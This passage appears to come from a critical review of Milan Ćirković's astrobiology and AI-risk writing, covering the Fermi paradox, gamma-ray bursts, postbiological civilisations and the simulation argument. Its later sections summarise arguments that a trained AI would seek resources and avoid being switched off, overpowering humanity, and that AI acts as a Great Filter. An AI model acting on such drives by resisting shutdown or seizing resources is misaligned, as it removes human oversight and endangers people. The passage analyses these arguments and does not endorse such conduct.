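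### The Galaxy as a grid of cells

Vukotić and Ćirković (2012), in *Astrobiological Complexity with Probabilistic Cellular Automata*, built a more detailed model using a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state in fixed time steps. The grid covers a ring from about 20,000 to 33,000 light-years from the Galaxy's centre, where they expect most habitable planets to be. Each cell is about 33 light-years wide and has one of four states: no life, simple life, complex life or a technological civilisation.

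In each million-year step, a cell may move up or down this scale. The probabilities depend on its state, its neighbours and catastrophes elsewhere in the Galaxy. Simple life takes about 1 billion years to appear, complex life another 3 billion and technology another 600 million, loosely following Earth's history.

On average over ten runs, civilisations first became numerous about 3 billion years before the present. Cells with simple life still outnumbered the others late in the runs. Most groups of neighbouring civilised cells were only a few hundred light-years across, and civilisations occupied a small part of the ring. Vukotić and Ćirković concluded that a history of catastrophes could explain the silence even if Earth is typical.

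However, the rules already make expansion very hard. A civilisation needs about 110 million years to settle a neighbouring cell, but on average it falls back to simple life after 20 million. At one cell every 110 million years, a wave of settlers would take some 40 billion years to cross the ring, compared with 1.3 million at 1% of the speed of light. Even so, by 500 million years ago every run had produced at least one group of civilisations stretching across the ring. Such groups have many gaps, and Earth could lie in one of them. That would explain why nobody has settled here, but not why we see no engineering nearby. Vukotić and Ćirković acknowledged that they had left out this second question.

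Ćirković has applied the same idea in other works. *On the Temporal Aspect of the Drake Equation and SETI* (2004) criticises the standard formula for the number of detectable civilisations because it treats the Galaxy as unchanging. The formula multiplies factors such as the rate of star formation and the share of planets with life. *Too Early?* (2006) responds to the physicist Ken Olum's puzzle that most observers in an infinite universe should belong to enormous civilisations, yet humans do not. Ćirković replied that such civilisations have not had time to form. His book *The Astrobiological Landscape* (2012) sets out the philosophical basis for studying life in this wider cosmic setting.

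Ćirković is hopeful about SETI because the phase transition implies that many civilisations should now be at a stage close to humanity's. In his phrase, Earth may be "rare in time, not in space". But *Cosmic Irony* acknowledges that this picture is ethically troubling, because in it random explosions exterminate the great majority of all forms of life that ever emerge.

### How much damage gamma-ray bursts do

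Ćirković took the lethal range of a gamma-ray burst from a 2002 calculation by John Scalo and Craig Wheeler, which implied that a burst could kill organisms with complex cells up to 46,000 light-years away. At that range, a burst in the inner Galaxy could reach the entire habitable ring. Recent work uses much shorter distances. *Are Local Group Dwarf Spheroidal Galaxies the First Safe Planet-hosting Environments?* (2025) assumes about 3,300 light-years for bursts, and 46 and 330 light-years for the two main types of supernova. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2025) describes the effect of supernovae on life as uncertain, although some researchers link them to at least one mass extinction.

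The beams are also narrow. The 2025 paper on dwarf galaxies assumes a width of 10 degrees, so a burst's two beams together cover about 0.4% of the sky. Barnes, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Life in the Cosmic Neighbourhood*, assume about 0.06%. With beams this narrow, a single burst cannot reset most of the Galaxy, however far it reaches, but the simulated plateaus needed a Q close to 1. Different bursts would hit different planets at different times, and some planets would escape.

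The other question is how far a burst sets evolution back. Its gamma rays create nitrogen oxides in the air, which destroy ozone and expose the surface to ultraviolet light for about a decade. A burst may have caused the late Ordovician extinction, which killed 85% of marine species about 445 million years ago. Barnes and colleagues note that biodiversity recovered within about 10 million years.

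Sade, Tsarfati and Birnholtz (2026), in *Gamma Ray Bursts Effects on Extinction and Survivability in the Galaxy*, examined how exposed our ancestors were to these bursts. Tsvi Piran and Raul Jimenez had estimated in 2014 that there was a 50% chance that a burst strong enough to destroy about 90% of Earth's ozone had hit the planet in the last 500 million years. Sade and colleagues accepted this estimate but argued that our ancestors were protected for most of that time. Until about 540 million years ago, there was no lasting ozone layer for life to depend on. Our ancestors then lived in water, which blocks ultraviolet light, until 350 to 375 million years ago, and many later ones were active mainly at night. That leaves only 100 to 200 million years in which a burst could have wiped out our line, and another line would probably have replaced it within about 100 million years.

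They concluded that bursts hold back land-based intelligence only where strong ones come more often than every 100 to 200 million years. Their figures imply a strong burst about every 570 million years at Earth's distance from the centre. By the formula above, the chance of avoiding one is 84% over 100 million years and 70% over 200 million, so most planets at this distance would get a long enough quiet period soon enough. The result also weakens the case against Carter, because if bursts did little harm before 540 million years ago, they cannot explain why evolution took so long during Earth's first 4 billion years.

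Barnes and colleagues support the idea that the danger has declined. In their simulations, young galaxies with rapid star formation are the most dangerous, and the present Milky Way is quite safe. Over a billion years, a planet in a galaxy like ours has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing all life to a supernova and a 1 in a million chance of losing it to a gamma-ray burst. Ćirković's explanation requires much less destruction, but it has to affect many planets together and last a long time, and the evidence on bursts now points against both. He has listed other possible causes, including comets sent towards planets by the Galaxy's gravity, and changes in climate when planetary systems cross spiral arms. But systems cross the arms at different times, so this would not reset them all together.

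### Machine civilisations in the cold

Ćirković's other explanation starts from what advanced civilisations might want. He developed it with Robert Bradbury, who had earlier proposed giant computers built around stars. In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (2006), they assumed that most advanced civilisations become postbiological, meaning that their main agents are machines, uploaded minds or other products of technology. They followed the historian Steven Dick, who thought that cultures mainly strive to maintain and improve their knowledge and intelligence. A postbiological civilisation with that aim would want to compute as efficiently as possible.

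The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. This minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules at 300 K, about room temperature, and 2.9 × 10^−23 joules at 3 K, close to the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. A computer at 3 K can therefore erase 100 times as many bits as one at 300 K with the same energy.

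Starlight warms the inner Galaxy more than its outskirts. At a large distance R from the centre, the equilibrium temperature falls as 1/√R, so the number of bits a computer can process per joule grows as √R. The outskirts also have fewer supernovae and more hydrogen that stars have not yet burned. Ćirković and Bradbury inferred that advanced civilisations migrate outwards until matter becomes too scarce. These civilisations would not broadcast either, because powerful signals waste energy and they would gain little from talking to much simpler minds.

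The energy saving is a weak reason to move. On the paper's figures for starlight and background radiation near the Sun, a black object far from any star would settle at about 3.5 K. In intergalactic space it would cool to 2.7 K, a gain of less than 30%. Even if the object also absorbed all the energy of the cosmic rays around it, moving it to intergalactic space would gain less than a factor of two. A civilisation can get most of the benefit by moving away from its own star.

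In *Against the Empire* (2008), Ćirković developed a case for staying small that is separate from the case for moving. The paper contrasts an "empire" that keeps expanding with a compact "city-state" that makes better use of what it already has. Ćirković and Bradbury had pointed out that city-states were far more common in human history than empires. Distance also slows a civilisation that works like a single computer. If two of its parts are 1,000 light-years apart, a question and its answer take 2,000 years.

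A civilisation could also disappear from view by giving up technology. Ćirković's paper *Permanence* discusses this idea, which comes from a novel by Karl Schroeder. In the novel, tool-making and conscious intelligence help a species for a time, then fade once it has adapted to its surroundings. Ćirković did not endorse the idea as the solution to the Fermi paradox.

### Sleeping until the universe cools

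If computers work better in the cold, a civilisation might benefit from waiting for the universe to cool. In *That Is Not Dead Which Can Eternal Lie* (2017), Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Ćirković called this strategy aestivation, after the summer dormancy of some animals. The civilisation would gather resources, shut down most of its activity and resume it when the cosmic background was much colder.

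The background cannot cool forever, because the horizon of an exponentially expanding universe gives off radiation at about 2 × 10^−30 K. That is about 10^30 times colder than today's background, so by Landauer's formula a fixed store of energy could then power roughly 10^30 times as many erasures. The background cools by a factor of e every 17 billion years, so it would take about 1.2 trillion years to reach this temperature.

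Charles Bennett, a pioneer of the physics of computation, replied in 2019 with the economist Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel. They objected that a computer can transfer its waste entropy to any system that is not yet in its most disordered state, and need not send it into the cosmic background. A blank memory, for example, can take in one unwanted bit for each blank bit it holds, whatever the temperature of the sky. This ratio does not improve with time, and the universe today has vast supplies of matter far from maximum disorder. A civilisation can therefore use these supplies now without waiting for the 10^30-fold gain.

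This removes the main motive for sleeping. Civilisations might still sleep for some other reason, but they would lose fuel as stars burned out, and they would have to stop anyone who stayed awake from taking the remaining fuel. That requires either an agreement among all civilisations or some kind of guard, which could be visible.

### Exceptions and tests

Ćirković prefers explanations in which a few causes cover every civilisation. Galaxy-wide resets would meet this standard if they existed. His *Geo-engineering Gone Awry* (2004, with Richard Cathcart) proposes that civilisations ruin their planets through engineering accidents. This explanation does not meet the standard, and he and Cathcart call it only a partial solution in the subtitle.

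The frugal explanation depends on shared motives. Ćirković and Bradbury listed eight assumptions and admitted that one was the most controversial: that all advanced civilisations, whatever their origins, try to process information efficiently. They treated this as a single cause that applies to all civilisations. But a single group that preferred to expand or broadcast could break the silence, and every civilisation would have to prevent this for billions of years. Ćirković makes the same objection to the zoo hypothesis.

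In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), Sergey Ivliev argues that once civilisations have self-sustaining robotic industry in space, sending small probes and robotic factories to other stars takes so few resources and is so useful that at least one of them would do it. That civilisation could fill its reachable neighbourhood in about 10 million years. He infers that no old, stable civilisation with such industry probably arose within reach of the Solar System. The expanding civilisations he describes would also be quiet, so an absence of huge engineering works would not be evidence against them.

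Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, suggests that civilisations could be invisible without being frugal. If a civilisation's technology improves at a rate α, astronomers can detect it for a time (1/α) ln(K_max/K_min), where K_min is the level at which it becomes detectable and K_max the level at which it becomes unrecognisable. Garrett assumes a millionfold improvement between the two, so a technology that doubles in capability every 5 years is detectable for about 100 years, and one that doubles every year for about 20. This argument applies only to technologies that civilisations abandon. Garrett concedes that slow developers and long-lived beacons would be easier to find, and he still recommends looking for waste heat.

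Finding a civilisation that had been active in the Galaxy for billions of years would be strong evidence against the phase transition. Survivors of the dangerous era might also leave visible works. Ćirković and Vukotić suggested in 2016 that a civilisation could protect itself from supernovae and gamma-ray bursts with swarms of small particles, which astronomers might detect.

Ćirković and Bradbury predicted that radio searches near the Sun would keep failing. The searches have kept failing, but this hardly helps their case, because anyone who thinks we are alone would predict the same. They also proposed looking for engineering at the edges of nearby spiral galaxies, which is a better test. A galaxy-wide industry would count against their view, and its absence so far fits it. They wanted to abandon or substantially revise Kardashev's scale, but in *Kardashev's Classification at 50+* (2015)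 Ćirković defended it as a guide for such searches.

Extreme efficiency also makes the explanation harder to test. Waste heat at 3 K is brightest at a wavelength of about 1 millimetre, where it would be hard to tell from the cosmic background. Infrared searches target much warmer objects, so an unsuccessful search is only weak evidence against the existence of the coldest machines.

Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, reject Hart's and Tipler's conclusion that we are alone, because astronomers have barely begun a systematic search of the Solar System for probes or traces of past visits. Signs of old mining or robotic factories in the asteroid belt would count against the city-state model, in which a civilisation has little reason to scatter parts of itself across the Galaxy. A single small probe would not count against the model, because Ćirković and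 Bradbury allowed for such probes.

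## AI, human enhancement and settling space

Ćirković expects most advanced civilisations to be postbiological, and he thinks humanity should be willing to become postbiological too. He sympathises with transhumanism, the view that people can improve the human condition through knowledge and technology. He sees AI both as a possible successor to biological intelligence and as a possible cause of extinction, though over two decades he has come to give the danger of extinction from AI less weight.

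Ćirković (2003) complained in *On the Importance of SETI for Transhumanism* that transhumanists took too little interest in extraterrestrials. Robin Hanson had argued that some step between lifeless matter and a visible spacefaring civilisation must be extremely improbable, and called it the Great Filter. If the early steps are easy, the filter probably lies ahead of humanity, so Bostrom thought that finding life on another planet would be bad news. Ćirković replied that finding an advanced civilisation would be good news, since it would prove that a civilisation can get past the filter. It might also show which technologies a society can use without destroying itself. The two views are compatible, because fossil microbes on Mars would make it more likely that the filter lies ahead of us, while a living civilisation a million years older than ours would show that it can be survived.

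The same paper lists nuclear, biological and nanotechnological disasters as the main threats and puts "the abuse of AI" among the less certain but potentially devastating ones. The phrase suggests people misusing AI rather than AI pursuing aims of its own. The 2010 paper on the anthropic shadow also counted AI among human-made existential risks.

In *Enhancing a Person, Enhancing a Civilization* (2017), Ćirković asked where human enhancement, such as drugs that improve memory or mood, would lead a whole civilisation over many generations, whereas bioethicists usually ask whether a person may use it. He also asked whether other civilisations follow a similar path. If they do, humans could learn something about their own future from SETI. In *Extraterrestrial intelligence and moral standing*, Ćirković and Katić (2022) argued for a moral duty to search for other intelligent beings, some of whom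 are likely to be morally enhanced. That likelihood depends on civilisations becoming kinder as they age, but a stable tyranny might last as long as a kind civilisation.

### AI and the simulation argument

In 2015 Ćirković connected AI to the idea that our world might be a computer simulation. Bostrom (2001), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, had argued that at least one of three propositions is true:

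1. Species like ours almost always die out before they become "posthuman", with technology far beyond today's.
2. Posthuman civilisations almost never run simulations of their own history.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

The argument assumes that a simulated brain would be conscious, and that people who cannot tell whether they are simulated should go by the numbers. Let f be the share of civilisations that become posthuman, and N the average number of complete histories that each of these simulates. For every real history there are then fN simulated ones, so the simulated share of all people with experiences like ours is

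fN / (fN + 1).

Unless f or N is tiny, this is close to 1. Preston Greene's *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* cites a conservative estimate from Bostrom that one advanced computer could simulate the whole of human history a million times a second. Bostrom did not conclude that we are simulated. Greene says he recommends dividing our confidence among the three propositions, and Harris's *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* says he gives the third a probability of about 20%.

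Cirkovic (2015), in *Linking simulation argument to the AI risk*, pointed out that Bostrom's simulation argument ignores the AI needed to run the simulations, and the existential risks that come with it. He concluded that under a range of plausible scenarios this link makes it less likely that we live in a simulation. The simplest reading is that simulating a whole history requires very advanced AI, that developing such AI may destroy a civilisation, and that fewer civilisations therefore survive to run simulations.

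How much this matters depends on where the risk enters the calculation. Suppose each surviving civilisation runs a million simulations and AI destroys 99% of civilisations before they can run any. Then fN is still 10,000, and 99.99% of people like us are simulated. AI would have to destroy all but one civilisation in a million to bring the share down to half. The risk matters more if it changes how confident we should be in the first proposition. Someone who gives each of the three propositions a probability of 1/3, and then decides that AI makes the first twice as likely relative to the others, ends up with 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the chance that we are simulated falls from 33% to 25%.

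Ćirković concluded from the result that humanity should give higher priority to "traditional" existential risks, such as the misuse of biotechnology, nuclear winter and supervolcanoes. This makes sense if the alternative is to worry that someone will switch off our simulation. But if the argument works because AI kills civilisations, it raises the priority of the risk from AI even more. The reasoning also has a gap, because an AI that destroyed its makers might simulate their history itself, perhaps to predict how other species behave, in which case the makers' extinction would not reduce the number of simulations.

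Greene reaches a similar conclusion about our world with a different argument. All the computing in a simulation runs on the simulators' own machines. If the simulated people start running simulations too, the load may become more than those machines can handle, and programmers usually terminate a runaway program. The simulators could alter the simulated people or the laws of physics instead, but that would spoil a study of how history might have gone. A civilisation about to run its first simulation has not died out and does want to simulate its past, so the first two propositions look false. It should therefore conclude that it is probably simulated itself, and that starting the simulation might end its world.

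Greene illustrates this with Margaret, a computer scientist who plans to run millions of simulations of her own life and to terminate any in which the simulated Margaret does the same. If she goes ahead, she has reason to think she is one of the simulated Margarets and is about to be terminated. If she refrains, that reason disappears. Civilisations that see the danger may also refrain, in which case few simulations would exist. Greene's argument supports the second proposition, whereas Ćirković's mainly supports the first. Greene's is also less gloomy, because it assumes that civilisations are cautious rather than that they die out.

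### After the machines

Cirkovic (2018), in *Post-postbiological evolution?*, asked what might come after machines or uploaded minds, which most writers on postbiological evolution treat as its final stage. He argued that in many scenarios the trend reverses and postbiological beings rejoin the living universe. Their technology would blend into its surroundings until nobody could distinguish the products of culture from the natural environment, though the beings themselves would not necessarily return to biological bodies. He compared this to an expanding Klein bottle, a closed surface on which inside and outside are the same side.

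Such a civilisation would be another possible answer to the Fermi paradox, since astronomers could observe its works and mistake them for natural objects. But Ćirković's own objection to the zoo hypothesis, that nobody can test it, applies here too unless he can name an object that looks natural but that nature would not produce.

### The 2026 essay on AI and extinction

Ćirković's bluntest statement on AI comes in *The penalty of Adams* (Ćirković, 2026), a review of *The Revolt Against Humanity* by Adam Kirsch, a poet and critic, and *More Everything Forever* by Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in physics. Kirsch finds an unexpected likeness between radical environmentalists and transhumanists, who both imagine a world without us. Radical environmentalists want humans to disappear for the sake of nature, while transhumanists look forward to new forms of intelligence that will take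 our place.

Ćirković answers that evolutionary progress does not require older forms to die out. Microbes that use oxygen did not eliminate those that live without it. Bacteria still thrive about two billion years after cells with nuclei evolved, species that reproduce without sex survive alongside sexual ones, and birds and lizards diversified while mammals spread. People who hear that AI is the next step in evolution and infer that it will exterminate us make the same mistake as Kirsch. Ćirković calls the inference "unsupported nonsense and potentially very dangerous crying wolf".

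His examples refute the claim that succession must end in extinction. They are much weaker evidence about whether humans would survive, because they concern very large groups and humanity is a single species. New Zealand had nine species of moa, large flightless birds. People arrived around 1300 and hunted all nine to extinction within roughly 150 years, though birds as a group survived. Steller's sea cow disappeared within three decades of its discovery by Europeans in 1741. Humans killed both animals for meat, not out of hostility, and were far more capable than their prey.

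This is close to the case that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the book Ćirković cites as his example of the faulty inference. Their argument does not depend on stages of evolution. They argue that because companies train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, the systems acquire drives that nobody chose. An AI with almost any goal would find energy, raw materials and freedom from interference useful. Humans use the same resources, and they might switch the AI off or build a rival. If the AI is much more capable than humans, it prevails and they die, even if it has no wish to harm them. A critic could deny that training produces such drives, that any one system would gain so large an advantage, or that people would fail to notice in time, but Ćirković's essay addresses none of these points.

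He had accepted part of this reasoning himself. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), he discussed Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. The standard example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Ćirković imagined another whose goal is to make as many spaceships as possible, and wrote that it would quickly defeat the paperclip-maker in any realistic conflict if both started with the same resources. In his example, the outcome depends on how useful each agent's goal is for gaining power. Yudkowsky and Soares say much the same about a contest between an AI and humanity.

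The essay also relies on Hanson's argument that AIs are our descendants, not competing aliens, and that natural selection favours creatures that help their descendants, however strange. But AIs carry no human genes, so they are descendants only in a cultural sense. And even if natural selection favours an outcome, that doesn't give people a reason to accept it if they think it terrible. It is especially odd for Ćirković to appeal to natural selection here, because he argued in 2019 that postbiological beings would leave it behind and that "kin" would mean something quite different to them.

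Ćirković cares most about whether human values continue. He says that "disappear" should mean to vanish without trace, and that humans would not disappear if they turned into posthumans who kept all human values, knowledge and creativity and added more. Many people who fear AI could agree, since they worry that the machines would keep none of these things. Hanson assumes the machines would keep them when he calls them "descendants", but neither biology nor the fossil record can show whether they would.

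Human survival would not rule out an existential catastrophe. Ćirković noted in 2019 that humans might live on in a kind of preserve, surrounded by friendly aliens, without realising their creative potential, and that Bostrom's definition would class this as an existential catastrophe. If so, the same applies to a preserve kept by machines. Humans could flourish there, as bacteria have alongside animals, and still not decide what happens to the planet.

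Ćirković still takes extinction seriously. He calls it a trivial insight that no future of any kind is possible without managing existential risks. His examples of realistic risks are supervolcanoes, pandemics from synthetic biology and runaway climate change; he does not include AI. He also presents enhancement as a form of protection. Kirsch hopes for a middle way that leaves humans as they are, and Ćirković asks how a liberal society of unenhanced people would deal with a fanatic who has weapons of mass destruction. He refers to the bioethicists Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who argued in 2012 that technology has advanced faster than human moral psychology. But the fanatic is the person least likely to volunteer for moral enhancement, and making it compulsory would conflict with the personal freedom that Ćirković defends elsewhere.

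### Ćirković's reply to Becker

Ćirković treats Kirsch as sincere but mistaken. He is scornful of Becker, whose book attacks existential risk research, space settlement and the Silicon Valley billionaires who pay for both. Much of the reply is invective about Becker's politics, but it contains three arguments.

Ćirković accuses Becker of contradicting himself on AI and on space, but Becker's positions are consistent in both cases. Becker calls superintelligent AI a fantasy but wants heavy regulation of the companies trying to build it. He also says humans are not leaving Earth, but warns that spaceflight will drain resources from better uses. A company can do a lot of harm while trying to build something impossible, and a space programme that is bound to fail can still waste a lot of money. Ćirković's objection works only against someone who wants regulation specifically because superintelligence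 would be dangerous.

His argument about Mars is better. Becker wrote that if an asteroid like the one that ended the age of dinosaurs were approaching, people would be safer staying on Earth than moving to the Mars base Elon Musk wants to build, because everyone on Earth would probably die, but everyone on Mars definitely would without supplies from Earth. Ćirković replies that Becker is judging all future settlements by one early plan. He imagines an engineer in Uruk around 3100 BC who knows only stone wheels and concludes that lands without the right stone will always have to import wheels. He says every settlement will depend on Earth at first, and that starting sooner will end that dependence sooner. This answers the claim that a Martian refuge is impossible, but it doesn't show that a settlement would become independent within a century or a millennium, and Becker is right that Earth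 would be safer until then.

The last argument concerns Becker's claim that humanity's greatest problems are social and need social rather than technological solutions. Ćirković borrows the novelist Ursula Le Guin's definition of technology as "the active human interface with the material world", and counts laws and institutions as technology too. That definition removes Becker's distinction but doesn't answer his practical question of whether money for rockets and AI would do more good if governments spent it on something else.

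### AI as the filter

In 2024 the astronomer Michael Garrett gave AI a much larger part in the Fermi paradox than Ćirković does. He proposed that AI is the Great Filter because civilisations develop superintelligent AI before they have settled other planets, and most then perish within about 200 years of becoming detectable. The number of civilisations detectable at any moment is the rate at which they appear multiplied by how long they last. If one appears somewhere in the Galaxy every 50 years and lasts 200, only four exist at a time, probably thousands of light-years apart. If each lasted a million years, there would be 20,000.

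The obvious objection to Garrett's filter is that an AI which replaced its makers could still send signals, build around stars and cross the Galaxy, at least as easily as they could have. If it wanted as much energy and matter as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, astronomers should be more likely to see it than to see its makers. (Anyone it had reached would not be alive to look, so observers would see only AIs that were still far away.) Garrett's filter therefore explains the silence only if the AI perishes too, for instance in a war between automated weapons, or if it stays hidden. A hidden AI would be one of Ćirković's frugal machine civilisations, and then its frugality would explain the silence, whatever happened to its makers.

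The proposal meets Ćirković's demand for few independent causes better than nuclear war does, since AI may be a technology that every advanced civilisation develops. But it must still hold without exception, and a single surviving machine would be an exception.

Garrett wants humanity to regulate AI and to settle other planets quickly. Settling other planets looks doubtful as a protection against AI. A settlement on Mars would be safe from an asteroid that hit Earth, but a hostile superintelligence could follow the settlers or arrive in their computers.

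### The exchange with Torres

Settling space might also create new dangers, as the philosopher Émile P. Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, argued in the journal *Futures* in 2018. As humans spread, they would split into many posthuman species with different bodies, minds, cultures and religions. Thomas Hobbes had argued in the 17th century that people without a common power over them live in a state of war. Torres thought that no government could keep the peace between the stars, because messages would take years or millennia to arrive. Each civilisation would have to fear attack by weapons it could not foresee, and so would have a motive to strike first. Some civilisations might also run simulations in which billions of conscious beings suffer. Torres presented this as a suffering risk, the danger of suffering on an astronomical scale, and concluded that humanity should reconsider expanding.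 A blog post, *the real issues with colonizing space* (2019), summarises a popular version in which the new species come to distrust and eventually try to destroy each other.

Ćirković replied in the same journal in 2019. He called Torres's paper the best of the sceptical literature and agreed that planners should consider suffering risks, but he rejected nearly everything else in it.

His main objection was that Torres gives posthumans the drives of biological humans, such as aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards kin, which came from natural selection. Uploaded minds would copy themselves easily, have no genes to pass on and face no real competition for space, so he expected them to be more peaceful than we are. But his own spaceship example counts against this. He used it to show that agents with pointless goals would die out while those that built spaceships would fill the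 universe with their values. This is also selection, acting on goals instead of genes, and it would favour expansion even if no one had inherited the urge to expand from biological ancestors.

He was more convincing about the practicalities of war. Torres had mentioned weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. Ćirković calculated that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take about 6 × 10^50 joules, equivalent to converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns into energy, and would last tens or hundreds of millions of years. He also argued that an invading fleet would arrive tired, late and far from its supplies. Defenders could destroy whatever it came to take, and it could get the same materials from billions of undefended stars without a fight. These points make conquest and plunder look pointless. They are weaker against Torres's central fear, because a frightened civilisation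 that wants only to destroy a rival would not need to supply an occupation.

Ćirković also argued that Torres's reasoning would apply to Earth, where posthumans will diversify too and enemies are much easier to reach. If diversity leads to war, humanity would have to suppress it at home, which he found repugnant. He blamed the worst atrocities in history on attempts to impose uniformity. Torres could answer that distance prevents policing, so a diverse Earth may stay peaceful even if a diverse Galaxy could not. Ćirković, however, distinguishes distances within the Solar System from those between stars, which Torres treats alike. A message crosses the Solar System in minutes or hours but takes years to reach the nearest stars, a delay that ancient empires coped with. Torres's argument is weakest against a colony on Mars, the only kind anyone is planning.

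Ćirković thinks staying on Earth has its own dangers. Other species could take the Galaxy's resources, and if Torres is right about how spacefaring factions behave, one of them might attack a defenceless Earth. Natural disasters will also wipe out a species that never leaves its planet. He gives the traditional estimate for a fatal asteroid impact as about 10^−8 per year. At that rate, the chance of avoiding one for a billion years is e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000.

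By the same figure, the risk over the next century is one in a million, or three in a million including super-eruptions, which Ćirković says are about twice as likely. Waiting 100 years to settle Mars would therefore add almost no risk from natural disasters. The case for going soon has to rest on dangers that humans create, and colonists may take some of those with them. According to the 2019 blog post, any early colony would also depend on Earth for vital supplies, so it would not survive for long if civilisation on Earth destroyed itself.

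Other sceptics have asked who would get the places. The anthropologist John Traphagan wondered which humanity space colonisation would save, and the philosopher Konrad Szocik asked who a refuge would be for. *We the Living*, a later defence of settlement, replies that biologically there is only one humanity, so there is nothing to choose between. That is true of the species, but someone would still have to choose which people boarded a ship with room for 1,000.

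Ćirković's support for settling space is hard to reconcile with his explanation of why we see no other civilisations. In "Against the Empire" he had argued that advanced civilisations do best as compact city-states. In his reply to Torres, he defends expansion as a strategy that has worked for species on Earth, but concedes that this "might no longer hold in the postbiological regime". The two positions are compatible if settlement means spreading to enough places to survive any single disaster and then stopping. A civilisation on a dozen worlds would be much safer than one confined to Earth and still nearly invisible from across the Galaxy.

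His warning about rivals does not fit this compromise. In 2003 he compared the coming era to a race in which many civilisations start turning the Galaxy's resources into lives and values at about the same time, and in 2019 he again feared that others would take what humans left. If advanced civilisations generally prefer to stay compact, humanity has few rivals. Even a few that preferred to expand would give humanity a reason to compete, but frugality would then no longer explain why none has arrived.
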